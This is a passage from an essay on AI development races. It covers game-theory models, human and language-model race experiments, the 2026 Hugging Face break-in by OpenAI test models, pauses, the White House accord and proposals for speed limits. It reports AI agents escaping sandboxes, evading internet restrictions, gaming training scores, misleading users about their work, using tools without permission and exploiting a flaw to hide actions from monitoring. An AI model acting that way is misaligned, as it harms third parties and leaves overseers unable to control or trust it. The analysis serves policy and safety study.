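In the first three rows, two projects do twice the damage of one. In the last row they do the same damage as one, which would happen if self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did. In that case, a player may as well start if the other already has, because the danger is there anyway, but starting is a mistake if the other hasn't.

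Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second project adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is between 2/3 and 1 and a stag hunt when d is between 1 and 2. When d is above 2, neither player starts a project.

Gan's race is a prisoner's dilemma in this sense, because each developer would gain by speeding up again even if all the others stayed slow. The middle region in Fudenberg and Koh's later model resembles a stag hunt, as does the middle range for equal states in Roussel and colleagues' table.

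Conitzer compares the last row to two neighbours who like candles and live in a building that may be extremely flammable. A single candle in either flat could burn down the whole building. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but each may light one if the other is going to anyway. Conitzer finds it odd that sensible people would end up both lighting candles, since not lighting them is the obvious starting point. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours had always lit tiny candles without trouble, and they carried on when only large ones were on sale. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead, and may carry on when the next step is much more dangerous.

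All of this assumes the players agree on what the damage would be. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which full self-improvement would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members had quite different outcomes in mind, from a stronger version of today's AI to one whose actions people couldn't understand at all.

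Such disagreement can start a race even when one side is very cautious. Suppose a second project adds half as much damage as the first, and one developer estimates d at 0.7 while its rival estimates it at 1.5. The first developer starts whatever its rival does. The rival would prefer that neither started, but it expects the first to go ahead. By its own estimate, it would then lose 1.25 by starting too and 1.5 by holding back, so it also starts.

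## What accidents and setbacks do to the race

In the models of shared danger, a catastrophe at one developer ruins them all, so a careless developer suffers only part of the harm it causes. AI companies' accidents so far have been much smaller, and the company at fault has borne much of the delay and expense itself. Such setbacks give a company a selfish reason to be careful. They can also change who leads, because rivals keep working while the company recovers.

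Suppose that skipping a safety check saves two weeks but causes an accident one time in ten, and that recovery takes three months. Skipping the check saves fourteen days and loses about nine to accidents on average, so a developer that cared only about its average speed would skip it. But its position in the race may matter more than the average. A developer four months ahead doesn't need the two weeks, and it would still lead after an accident. A developer one week behind would take the lead nine times out of ten by skipping the check, as long as its rival didn't skip it too. The risk of a private setback may therefore restrain a developer least when it is slightly behind.

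### A race game with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development. They recruited 338 people online and paired them, and each person ran a company in a technology race against their partner. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development simultaneously and then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine.

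Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and two companies that were level split it. The winner then faced the risk of a setback that wiped out its entire payoff, prize included. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development:

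risk of a setback = cap × unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner that had chosen unsafe development in three of nine rounds faced a 20% risk. The loser faced no risk and kept its small payoffs from each round, but it didn't receive the prize if the winner had a setback.

Here is what one player earns on average in a nine-round race under these rules:

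| Choices over nine rounds | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

If players had to be safe all the time or unsafe all the time, a cap of 60% would produce a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching its rival. Being safe earns 59 instead of 49 against a safe rival, and being unsafe earns 27 instead of 5 against an unsafe one. But a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so a player who is unsafe just once, against a rival who never is, earns about 100 even with the 90% cap. The rival has the same incentive, so neither player is secure if it stays safe.

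People often chose unsafe development in every group, including the one with the 90% cap. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, but they found no difference. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict how they played either.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. When the players were level, the odds that a player who had just been safe would switch to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later. After a round in which both had been safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

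That last result gives the study its title, but it is the weakest of the three. It barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and fell short in another. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead no longer made the next choice safer. Fernández Domingos and Han found all three patterns by exploring the data after their registered predictions failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. The finding that carelessness spreads from one player to the other is firmer, and it matters more for an industry in which companies watch each other closely.

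### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models, each playing against itself, and compared the results with the data from people. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
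| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it didn't play like a typical person. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the players by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Claude Opus 5 used only two of them, both of which start with a safe move by each side, and GPT-5-nano used three cautious ones 95% of the time. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the cap on the risk.

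Neither people nor models followed the theory. Pham and colleagues rebuilt a simulation from the original study. In the simulation, players gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. It predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time with a cap of 10%, 98% with a cap of 60% and only 2% with a cap of 90%.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new positions after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for the current round, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, a difference small enough to be chance. Qwen wasn't one of the seven models in the main comparison, so how well those seven understood the game is unknown.

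In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, much as the original study would suggest. But when the researchers told it that its company's executive liked risk, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). A company that let an AI decide how to trade speed against safety could get different decisions after changing the model or a sentence in its instructions.

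Both studies leave out much of what makes AI accidents important. In the game, an accident harms only the winner and never puts the rival ahead. Real accidents have harmed others and put rivals ahead, or threatened to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was running a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and had meant to keep the models off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Many copies of it got online, exchanged messages and looked for answers, mostly to test questions that no OpenAI model had solved. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private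 data and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but none of this improved their scores.

OpenAI missed early signs. A team there had noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. It called the incident a "warning shot" and calculated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

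OpenAI then slowed down, as it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped its best models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then restored limited access fairly quickly. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor far more of its training and testing, which took roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

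Around the time of the accident, OpenAI also had a separate problem. On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and slowed its release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large training run restarted on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, at first for a limited group of customers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

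In another, smaller incident in September, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and used a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At about the same time, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it more often misled users about what it had done and used tools without permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

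Rivals kept releasing models throughout.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models break into Hugging Face | Moonshot announces Kimi K3; Anthropic discloses incidents of its own |
| August | Pauses some training for two weeks; restarts its largest run on the 28th | Anthropic pauses some higher-risk training |
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Meta and Google update their leading models |
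| Late September | Pauses again; cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| October | Resumes training on the 1st | Meta introduces Muse Wonder |
| Mid-November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the rankings |

### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models hadn't needed to break out. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and recorded 19 attempts to hack third parties, including one to insert malicious code into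 an open-source project (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). By mid-August every major AI lab had reported a cyber incident, which would include Meta and Google (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. But on 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and that some were still on hold. A training environment is a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring.

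Anthropic had already given up some development work for prevention earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its scores. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and temporarily stopped developing most new product features.

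Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse accidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. The company benefits from this conclusion, but the experiment supports the view that these accidents come from a training flaw that several developers share.

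### What the accident cost OpenAI

OpenAI's two pauses stopped the affected training for a total of 25 days in the ten weeks after it discovered the break-in. If no rival had paused, OpenAI would have lost a little less than a month relative to its competitors. That is small compared with the lag of Chinese models, but enough to reverse the order of two American companies that are a few weeks apart. Anthropic also paused some training, so OpenAI probably lost less ground than that.

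Monitoring could delay OpenAI more than the pauses in the long run. If OpenAI had to add 20% to the compute for all its research, the same chips would support 83% as much work. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would go about 9% slower, and it would lose another two weeks roughly every five months. The 9% slowdown is an upper limit, since the 20% applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors. If rivals monitor their models just as closely, the slowdown doesn't change the order of the developers in the race.

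On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but nobody knows where OpenAI would have ranked without the accident. The top position had been changing hands every few weeks for years, and OpenAI also slowed Astra because of its cyber abilities, which it would have had to do anyway. It is also unclear how much the accident contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model failed OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI had raised its standards after July and might have released a similar model before then.

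The setback could also appear late. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect "further-out releases" and not the next ones. Some of the models that draw on the delayed large run may not have come out yet.

A pause can also help a company keep researchers. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left around this time, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. There is little sign that customers or investors punished either company. Anthropic's record share sale came less than four months after it disclosed its own incidents.

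OpenAI's first response was to restrict the models it uses for research, and this kind of restriction will slow research more as AI does more of the work. A company whose AI doubles its research speed loses about half a month's progress by switching the AI off for a month. If the AI makes research 5.4 times as fast, the company loses about four fifths of a month's progress, and under full self-improvement it loses the whole month's progress. In each case, its head start shrinks by at most the length of the shutdown. A developer with a three-week lead and no human researchers to carry on would therefore find it very hard to stop for a month after an accident.

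### Llama 4

Meta's worst setback was a disappointing release, not a safety problem. In April 2025 it released the first two models of its Llama 4 family, and one of them reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. It soon emerged that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and that the version people could download ranked around 32nd. Meta denied having trained on test questions. Developers found the models disappointing, and Meta postponed the family's largest model indefinitely.

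That summer Meta paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new superintelligence lab. Meta was back among the leading American companies by autumn 2026, but its Muse Wonder model came out 18 months after Llama 4 and still ranked well behind Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

This failure delayed Meta far longer than the break-in delayed OpenAI. After a pause, a developer resumes with the same people, methods and knowledge. Meta had to find out why its methods had stopped working, and it replaced much of its leadership in the process. It could do so only because its advertising business paid for everything. A company that depended on revenue from Llama 4 might not have survived.

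In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, couldn't make it work, and went back to Nvidia's. Its next major model, V4, came out more than a year after R1. The delay, like Meta's, was several times longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. So far, a developer worried about falling behind has had more reason to fear an ordinary technical failure than a safety pause.

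### The Comet and the 707

The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. No competitor had a jet airliner in regular service until several years later. Three Comets broke up in flight, in May 1953, January 1954 and April 1954, killing everybody on board. The British authorities then withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly.

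Government engineers put a whole Comet cabin in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because the repeated strain had cracked the metal. The investigators published their findings, so Boeing and Douglas in the United States could design their jets to avoid the same fault.

An improved Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958. Boeing's 707 entered service three weeks later and carried about twice as many passengers. Boeing eventually built about a thousand 707s, and de Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions.

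The Comet crashes wiped out de Havilland's head start of about six years over Boeing, but Boeing might have won without them, only later. The 707 was bigger and cheaper to run per passenger, and American air force orders for a related tanker aircraft helped pay for its development.

The first developer to reach a new level of ability is also the first to face its dangers, and rivals can learn from that developer's accidents without having their own. For example, OpenAI's disclosure recently prompted Anthropic to check its 141,000 test runs. The leader's accidents therefore tend to help followers catch up, as long as somebody publishes what went wrong.

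### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless taxi rides at any hour across San Francisco. Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors, and Waymo to Google's parent company, Alphabet. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

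Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had held back information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

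Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Cruise's problems can't explain all of that growth, since Waymo was already a strong competitor and had a patient owner. But the accident removed its main rival in the city, and regulators didn't treat all driverless cars as unsafe.

The cover-up probably did Cruise more damage than the collision, which a human driver had started. It also made the accident easier to blame on one company, because only Cruise had been dishonest.

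### When one company's accident hurts the others

An accident hurts only one company in an industry when outsiders can trace it to something that only that company did. They couldn't do this after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, because other plants had similar reactors and similarly trained operators. Nobody died, but public trust in the whole industry fell. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, although orders had already been falling because of rising costs. Within a year of the accident, nuclear plant owners set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants, because each now had a stake in how carefully the others worked. The political reaction to a small accident can thus hurt a whole industry, even if the physical damage never leaves the site.

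The Hugging Face incident's cause looks more like Three Mile Island's than Cruise's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic partly blame training that rewards a model for getting a high score by any means, and developers throughout the industry train models in similar ways. The consequences for AI have been milder than they were for nuclear power. More than 1,100 employees of four companies signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development if needed (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026), but no government stopped the companies' work. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), but few members of the public had suffered any harm they could see.

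How much an accident costs a company also depends on whether its customers can go elsewhere. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. Most airlines still kept their orders, because Airbus, the only other large supplier, had sold its production for years ahead. AI customers can switch models in days, which should make an accident more expensive for the developer, but only if a rival has enough compute to serve them. When chips are scarce, a developer may lose few customers even after a serious accident.

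New rules need a ready proposal as well as harm, as the drug thalidomide shows. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly in Europe. The United States had never approved it and had few cases, but in 1962 the alarm helped Congress pass a much stricter drug law. This revived a bill of Senator Estes Kefauver's that had been struggling for other reasons. The law's timing depended on the disaster, but much of its content already existed. In AI, a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue agents in the autumn of 2026, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks, in a lawsuit that dates from before the break-in. What lawmakers do after a worse accident may depend on which proposals are ready by then.

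The kind of rule a government imposed after an accident would affect who leads and by how much. If it stopped every developer for three months, a four-month head start would shrink only by what followers learned in the meantime. A ban on AI above a certain ability would stop only the leader until its rivals caught up. If every model needed an expensive safety review, the cost would be hardest on small developers and might protect the leader.

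All of these effects depend on the accident becoming known. Cruise's collision happened on a public street, and Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its own systems. An accident inside a developer's data centre may have no outside witness, and even the developer may not notice it. More accidents will happen there as AI does more of the research. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. A leader that hid an accident would keep its place for a while, and its rivals would go on to make the same mistake.

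## Agreements to slow down and threats to stop a rival

A developer that slows down alone risks losing its place to rivals that don't, so in 2026 several companies and researchers looked for ways to slow down together. An agreement to do this needs a limit that applies to every member, a way to check that they keep to it, a penalty for breaking it, and enough members that no outsider can take the lead. States that can't agree may instead try to deter a rival's AI project by threatening and preparing to sabotage it.

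### The calls for a slowdown

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier AI development. The company expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, with rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought verifying compliance would be much harder than under an arms treaty, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and the inputs to training have many other uses. The United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, but the inspection systems and trust behind such treaties took decades to build.

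According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI company employees who signed July's open letter also wanted this option and asked the American government to support an international effort to build it.

On 12 September, the head of Anthropic went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

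His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

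Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would take in such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little to slow self-improvement, because developers use unreleased models for their own research.

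Demis Hassabis also expressed support. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the two governments that matter most, the US and China, did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of controls, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they break into systems they shouldn't. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and a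 board committee oversees the results.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

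Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that fails to keep a public promise. But none of the companies that made the joint commitment promised anything about speed, so a developer could pass every audit while doubling the pace of its research.

Each developer therefore still gains as much as before from going faster, so Gan finds that the accord doesn't slow the race. Good audits could even speed it up a little. If they made safety research 25% more productive and the pace didn't change, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 63%. But the racing developers would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, which would cancel about a quarter of the safety gain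 and leave the chance at 66%.

Restraint by one company also has a limited effect in the model. If one of the three developers nearly stops its capability research, or only cuts it to 10% of its compute, risk falls by less than a third as much as it would if all three made the same cut.

Amodei instead describes a "race to the top", in which a developer adopts a good practice, wins recruits because of it, and so pushes others to copy it. The evaluators are a fair example, since OpenAI promised to let them in soon after Anthropic did. But slowing down, unlike letting in evaluators, could leave a company behind its rivals. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to go faster by staying at the front.

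The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by then.

### What a speed limit could look like

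The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, described four ways for the American government to limit the speed of AI development. It suggests starting with the simplest and choosing only one of the middle two.

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | Companies can prepare training data for later and keep improving efficiency |
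| Shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it helps least |
| Older models for research | AI may help with AI research only nine months after its training ends | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Maximum risk | About 1% a month per company, as judged by outside assessors | Depends on assessors' judgement, which companies and governments may try to influence |

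The second option requires the company to publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions, because a regulator can't easily tell safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would bear the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

The two minimums leave 5% of compute for capability research, and the group assumes that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. In Gan's equations, cutting capability research from 50% to 10% of compute lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only about 28.

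Limiting research to older models would slow developers only a little if AI progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, but it would slow them a great deal if progress is very fast. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule without expecting to give up much, which may make it the easiest of the four to agree on.

The risk limit comes closest to what the group cares about, since it lets a company go faster when it can show that this is safe. Even so, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a permanent AI takeover. The group's own example is similar, with a 40% risk under this rule and 75% at full speed. If the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total from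 rising, the limit would have to fall as the period got longer.

### Anthropic's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

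The better the new model is, the more a wait slows research. If research would go 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a developer that waits 14 days does work in that time that would have taken about nine days with the new model, so it loses about five days.

| Wait | Days lost if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Days lost if it makes research 3 times as fast | Most that six generations could lose |
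|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 | 9 | 84 |
| 60 days | 20 | 40 | 360 |
| 90 days | 30 | 60 | 540 |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which AI becomes critically capable six generations after self-improvement takes off, and finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. The wait is far too short to work as a brake, but it also gives people two weeks to examine a new model before it starts to shape its successor, which is much better than nothing.

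Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while small-scale research on new models continues.

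Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. The waiting period exempts safety work, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 in November. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement has legal consequences.

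Anthropic seems to have lost some of its lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI also lost some weeks when it paused training, but it did so after accidents and security worries of its own. None of these delays came from an agreement, so no rival had to match them.

### Checking a limit and punishing a breach

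Embedded evaluators are the most developed proposal for checking compliance. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Evaluators could see whether a company was using a new model for research too early. If they were free to report it, that would answer the Tech Trenches objection. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its safety practices. Confidentiality could limit what evaluators publish, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

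The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and harsh penalties could be enough to enforce an agreement among companies in one country. States are harder to check, because they can tamper with equipment or build secret data centres. The group therefore wants engineers to develop devices that monitor the networks inside data centres, and modifications that let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would also have to find "dark compute", chips that the agreement doesn't cover.

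The penalty for a breach also has to outweigh the gain. Gan assumes that each month of head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%. On that assumption, if one of three evenly matched developers secretly gained three months, its chance of winning the commercial prize would rise from 33% to 38.5%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, the cheating would be worth about $52 billion. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to be more than $100 billion to make cheating unprofitable.

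Delaying a developer that cheats may be a better penalty than fining it. If a regulator caught half of all cheats and could stop their training, it would have to delay each one it caught by a little over six months to cancel the expected advantage of a three-month gain. Amodei's proposed law would let authorities block training or release when a model fails to meet safety standards, so a frontier developer has already asked for something close to the necessary power.

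### The antitrust problem

American competition law treats agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output as illegal almost automatically. It is more lenient towards joint research and technical standards, where courts weigh the benefits against the harm. An agreement to hire auditors looks like a standard, while an agreement not to train a stronger model before March looks more like a restriction on output, even if its purpose is safety.

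In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. The case is an awkward precedent for AI developers who agree to slow down. Their motive would be very different, but they too would be competitors agreeing to hold back a technology.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but warns that the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The accord sets no speed limit, but Gan notes that it may still raise antitrust concerns because it commits competitors to meet regularly to set standards.

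The government could avoid most of the antitrust risk by setting the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Both routes require an administration that wants a slowdown.

### China

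The AI Futures Project thinks American companies could stop improving their models and spend about a year on safety before Chinese developers caught up. If China came close to overtaking them, the American companies could speed up again.

Slowing down might leave a developer with a larger lead than racing. The group thinks American developers are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might soon steal superhuman AI from a company that raced to build it. A company that improved its security first would get there later but keep what it had built. This argument only works if security actually improves during the slowdown, which is one reason Anthropic's 18,000 repairs may matter as much as its six weeks.

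An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development could provide years, possibly decades, of extra time. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the two countries coordinate before either heavily regulates its own companies. All AI research would become public, which would make cheating easier to detect and less rewarding, and chips would be modified so that they could run existing models but not train new ones.

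During a long agreement, chips would keep piling up while nobody used them for research, so if the agreement collapsed, both sides could race far faster than before. To address this, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten both sides with the loss of their chips.

The actual talks are far more modest. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to discuss warnings and shared ways of testing advanced AI at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show either side how fast the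 other's AI was advancing.

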